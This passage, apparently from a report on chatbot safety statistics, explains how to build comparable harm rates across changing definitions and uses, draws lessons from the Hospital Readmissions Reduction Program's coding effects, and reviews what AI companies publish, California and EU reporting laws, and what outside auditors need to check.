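When an operator changes a definition or a classifier, it should apply the old and new versions to the same cases for at least one period. Suppose it widens its definition of harm in August. Staff apply both definitions to July's personal conversations and find 26 harmful conversations per 10,000 under the old definition and 31 under the new one.

The quick way to revise January's figure is to multiply it by 31/26, which gives 23.8. This assumes that the wider definition adds the same proportion of cases in both months, so the rise stays at 30%. Rereading January's sample under the new definition is safer. If staff find 22 harmful conversations per 10,000, the rise from January to July becomes 41%. The operator should therefore keep a protected sample of old conversations as long as privacy rules allow, and print the revised January figure next to the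 original.

New uses are harder to deal with because they have no earlier rate. Suppose the chatbot starts handling payments in October. By the following January, the technical rate has fallen from 1.5 to 1.4 and the personal rate from 26 to 24. The operator compares July with January using only those two strata and July's mix. This gives a fall of about 7%, so the operator lowers the index by the same proportion, from 131 to 122. The operator can include payments in the next comparison, once they have a rate in both periods. The same method works when a use disappears.

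This is called *chaining*, and it has two weaknesses. One is that the first January figure for payments never raises the index. With 20 million payment conversations at 15 harmful per 10,000, the index could fall while leaving out 30,000 harmful conversations. The operator therefore has to report a new stratum separately, with its own count and rate.

A chained index can also drift. If both stratum rates returned to their January values after July, an index chained on July's mix would be 98 instead of 100. Drift can build up over many links, which is a reason to update the weights yearly rather than weekly.

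### Diagnostic coding and hospital readmissions

Fixed weights give little protection if the operator can change who belongs in each category. An American hospital programme shows that such changes can have a large effect even when nobody intends to deceive.

Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut Medicare payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. At first it covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The expected number depends on how ill the patients are, according to the diagnoses that hospitals record. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell, and many people credited the programme.

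Around the same time, a new format for electronic claims allowed hospitals to list more diagnoses for each patient. A hypothetical hospital with 200 actual and 200 expected readmissions has a ratio of 1.00. If it records extra diagnoses for the same patients, the expected number might rise to 220. The ratio would then fall to 0.91, even though the same people were readmitted.

Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the new format accounted for 48% of the apparent decline in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions. After they also adjusted for differences in starting rates, the remaining decline was statistically indistinguishable from the declines in two comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the whole system by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

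Researchers also disagree about whether the programme caused more deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues found in 2018 that the death rate within 30 days of discharge after heart failure had risen by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme's announcement. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by another 0.52 after the penalties began. The death rate after pneumonia also rose faster, but the rate after heart attacks did not. Rohan Khera and colleagues, also in 2018, studied the same three conditions and found no change in the trend when the programme was announced or when the penalties began.

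The dispute depends partly on how to extend a trend that was already rising, and partly on which patients were admitted. If hospitals began to treat milder cases without admitting them, the patients they did admit would be sicker on average, and more of them would die even if care was as good as before. The evidence doesn't establish that the programme caused deaths, but a fall in readmissions alone doesn't show that patients were better off.

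A chatbot's figures could change in the same way. If a new classifier moved 10 million of July's technical conversations into the personal category, the number of harmful conversations expected at January's rates would rise from 125,000 to 144,000. The ratio of actual to expected would then fall from 1.34 to 1.16, removing about half of the apparent excess. To guard against this, the operator can also sort each new sample by the old rules, and can use characteristics it can't easily relabel, such as country, as a check.

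### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish

No large AI company is known to publish a report like the completed example. Meta comes closer in some respects. It has issued regular reports on harmful posts for years, and these estimate the share of views that went to posts breaking each of several rules. Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts and appeals, along with research papers such as the disempowerment study described earlier.

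| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Weekly users, but not users in distress | Banned accounts and appeals | Posts acted on and appeals |
| Aggregate rate | Shares of users and messages, October 2025 | Share of conversations, one week in December 2025 | Share of views, in a regular series |
| Breakdown | By type of problem | By topic | By rule broken |
| Mix of uses | In separate usage studies | In the Economic Index | Not alongside the rates |
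| Standardised rate or decomposition | No, but replay compares models on the same conversations | No | No |
| Uncertainty | None with the October figures | Confidence intervals | Ranges or upper limits |
| Changes in method | General warning | Described in each study | Notes and revised figures |
| Comparable history | No | 14 months of rated conversations | Several years |

OpenAI and Meta break down harms by type of problem or by rule. Nobody can calculate a mix effect from that, because it requires a breakdown of the users or conversations in which the harms might occur. Anthropic's breakdown by topic divides the conversations, so it is the most useful of the three for explaining a trend, but it comes from research papers, not a regular series.

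### Steven Adler's request to OpenAI

Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, published an article in *The New York Times* the day after the company released its October 2025 figures. In the version DT Next published as *Moral hazard*, he asked OpenAI to report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other harms. He also objected that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved. Georgetown Law (2025) added that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates.

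OpenAI did promise in October to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, but Adler had asked about users rather than model tests.

The later releases include only part of what he requested. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and announces new tests with long simulated conversations, but it gives no rates of distress. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, newer models followed OpenAI's policies in roughly 99% of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Like OpenAI's earlier test scores, these figures don't cover real conversations.

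OpenAI's first report on teenagers followed in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that less than 2% of teenage users talk to the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or stopped within five minutes. That figure is poor evidence that reminders work, because many of those conversations would have ended anyway and there is no comparison group.

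On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's teenage version had often alerted parents late or not at all when the group's test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that the testers may have finished too early. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked for long enough. The group used a little over a dozen accounts, which is too few to establish a failure rate, but a test of that size can reveal a fault that wouldn't show up in a company's averages.

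OpenAI's replay of GPT-5.5 conversations is probably the closest thing to a historical comparison, and it compares two models fairly. But none of these releases repeats the October 2025 estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and Adler's main request remains unmet.

Relying on voluntary reports is also a problem because companies can choose what to publish. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's earlier warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A company that publishes only when the news is good will report a series of improvements regardless of what happens to its users. Publishing on fixed dates is a simple remedy.

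### What California law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. From 1 July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from these reports online.

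The law requires a count, but no rate or breakdown. The annual report may include only the listed information, so an operator can't add its number of users, though it can publish that number elsewhere. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but they don't have to report the results.

A count of referrals is very hard to interpret alone. Suppose 10,000 users a month are in crisis, and the chatbot recognises 8,000 of them and refers each one once. If its classifier gets worse and recognises only 5,000, referrals fall by 38%. A reader could conclude that fewer users were in crisis, when the chatbot had missed more of them.

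An earlier version of SB 243 would have helped a little. According to the California Legislature's analysis, that draft would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits. The final text includes none of these requirements.

Another law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), signed on 10 September 2026, has since brought back audits for companion chatbots that children can use. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, existing chatbots need their first audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

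The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves SB 243's annual report unchanged. It requires operators to assess the risk of harm to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to document how they tested it. Its audits examine internal controls and compliance. Neither the risk assessments nor the audits have to include a rate of harm among real users, so a company could comply fully without anyone learning whether the risk to children had gone up or down.

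### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on reports of individual incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems have a similar duty to report to national authorities, but most of the Act's requirements for these systems haven't taken effect yet. Neither duty requires a rate or a breakdown by user group. Incident reports alone can't show a trend in risk, for the same reason that the news databases discussed earlier can't.

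The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, requires companies to publish more figures, including counts of the content they moderate and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Platforms also publish their average number of monthly users in the EU, which gives readers a possible denominator. But the counts of moderated content measure what a company found and acted on, not how much harm its users encountered. The Act applies to a chatbot only to the extent that it counts as a platform or search engine.

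A small amendment would make these laws much more useful for judging safety. California could ask for the numbers of monthly users, detected crises and referrals in each age band, and an estimate of how many crises the classifier misses. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, describes a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and recommends that the law mandate transparency.

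### What an outside auditor needs to check

Errors are more likely in the numbers that go into $\sum_k w_k r_k$ than in the arithmetic, so an auditor who checks only that the sum is 5.6 will miss them.

The auditor should first compare the reported number of conversations with server or billing records, which can reveal a product that the operator left out, such as a separate coding agent. The auditor should then use dated copies of the strata, weights and definitions to check whether the operator chose them before the period began. The auditor should also compare the list of changes with the engineers' release records, because whoever wrote the report may not have thought a new system prompt or routing rule was worth mentioning.

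To check the harm rates, the auditor should draw a sample directly from the logs and have independent reviewers label it. The reviewers shouldn't know which month or model a conversation came from, or they may expect the newer model to do better. Rechecking only the cases that the operator called harmful can find false alarms but not missed harm.

Finding missed harm takes a large sample. If reviewers check 3,000 personal conversations that the operator called harmless and find nothing wrong, up to about 10 per 10,000 could still be harmful. July's personal rate could then be as high as about 36 per 10,000 instead of 26. To bring the limit down to 1 per 10,000, the reviewers would have to check 30,000 conversations and find nothing.

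Changes to the categories need a separate test. The auditor can re-sort a few thousand old conversations by the current rules and count how many change stratum. Sorting recent conversations by the old rules would show whether the operator had made its users look riskier on paper, as extra diagnoses did for hospital patients.

California's new audits may not allow all of this. SB 1119 gives auditors access to documentation that is "reasonably necessary" for their work, but operators can restrict note-taking and copying, or insist that auditors review material on the premises. These limits are reasonable for transcripts about suicide, provided that auditors can read the transcripts. The Attorney General can request the full audit report, but it is confidential, and the public sees only a high-level summary. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to pay for an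 independent audit every year and publish the report, although they can remove confidential information.

Independence matters as much as access, since the operator usually pays the auditor. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that a separate California law will create a registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the businesses they audit. Meta voluntarily hired the accounting firm EY to examine the figures in its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded in 2022 that Meta had stated them fairly. An audit like this checks whether a company followed its own definitions, so a chatbot's auditor should also be free to say that a definition leaves out an important harm.
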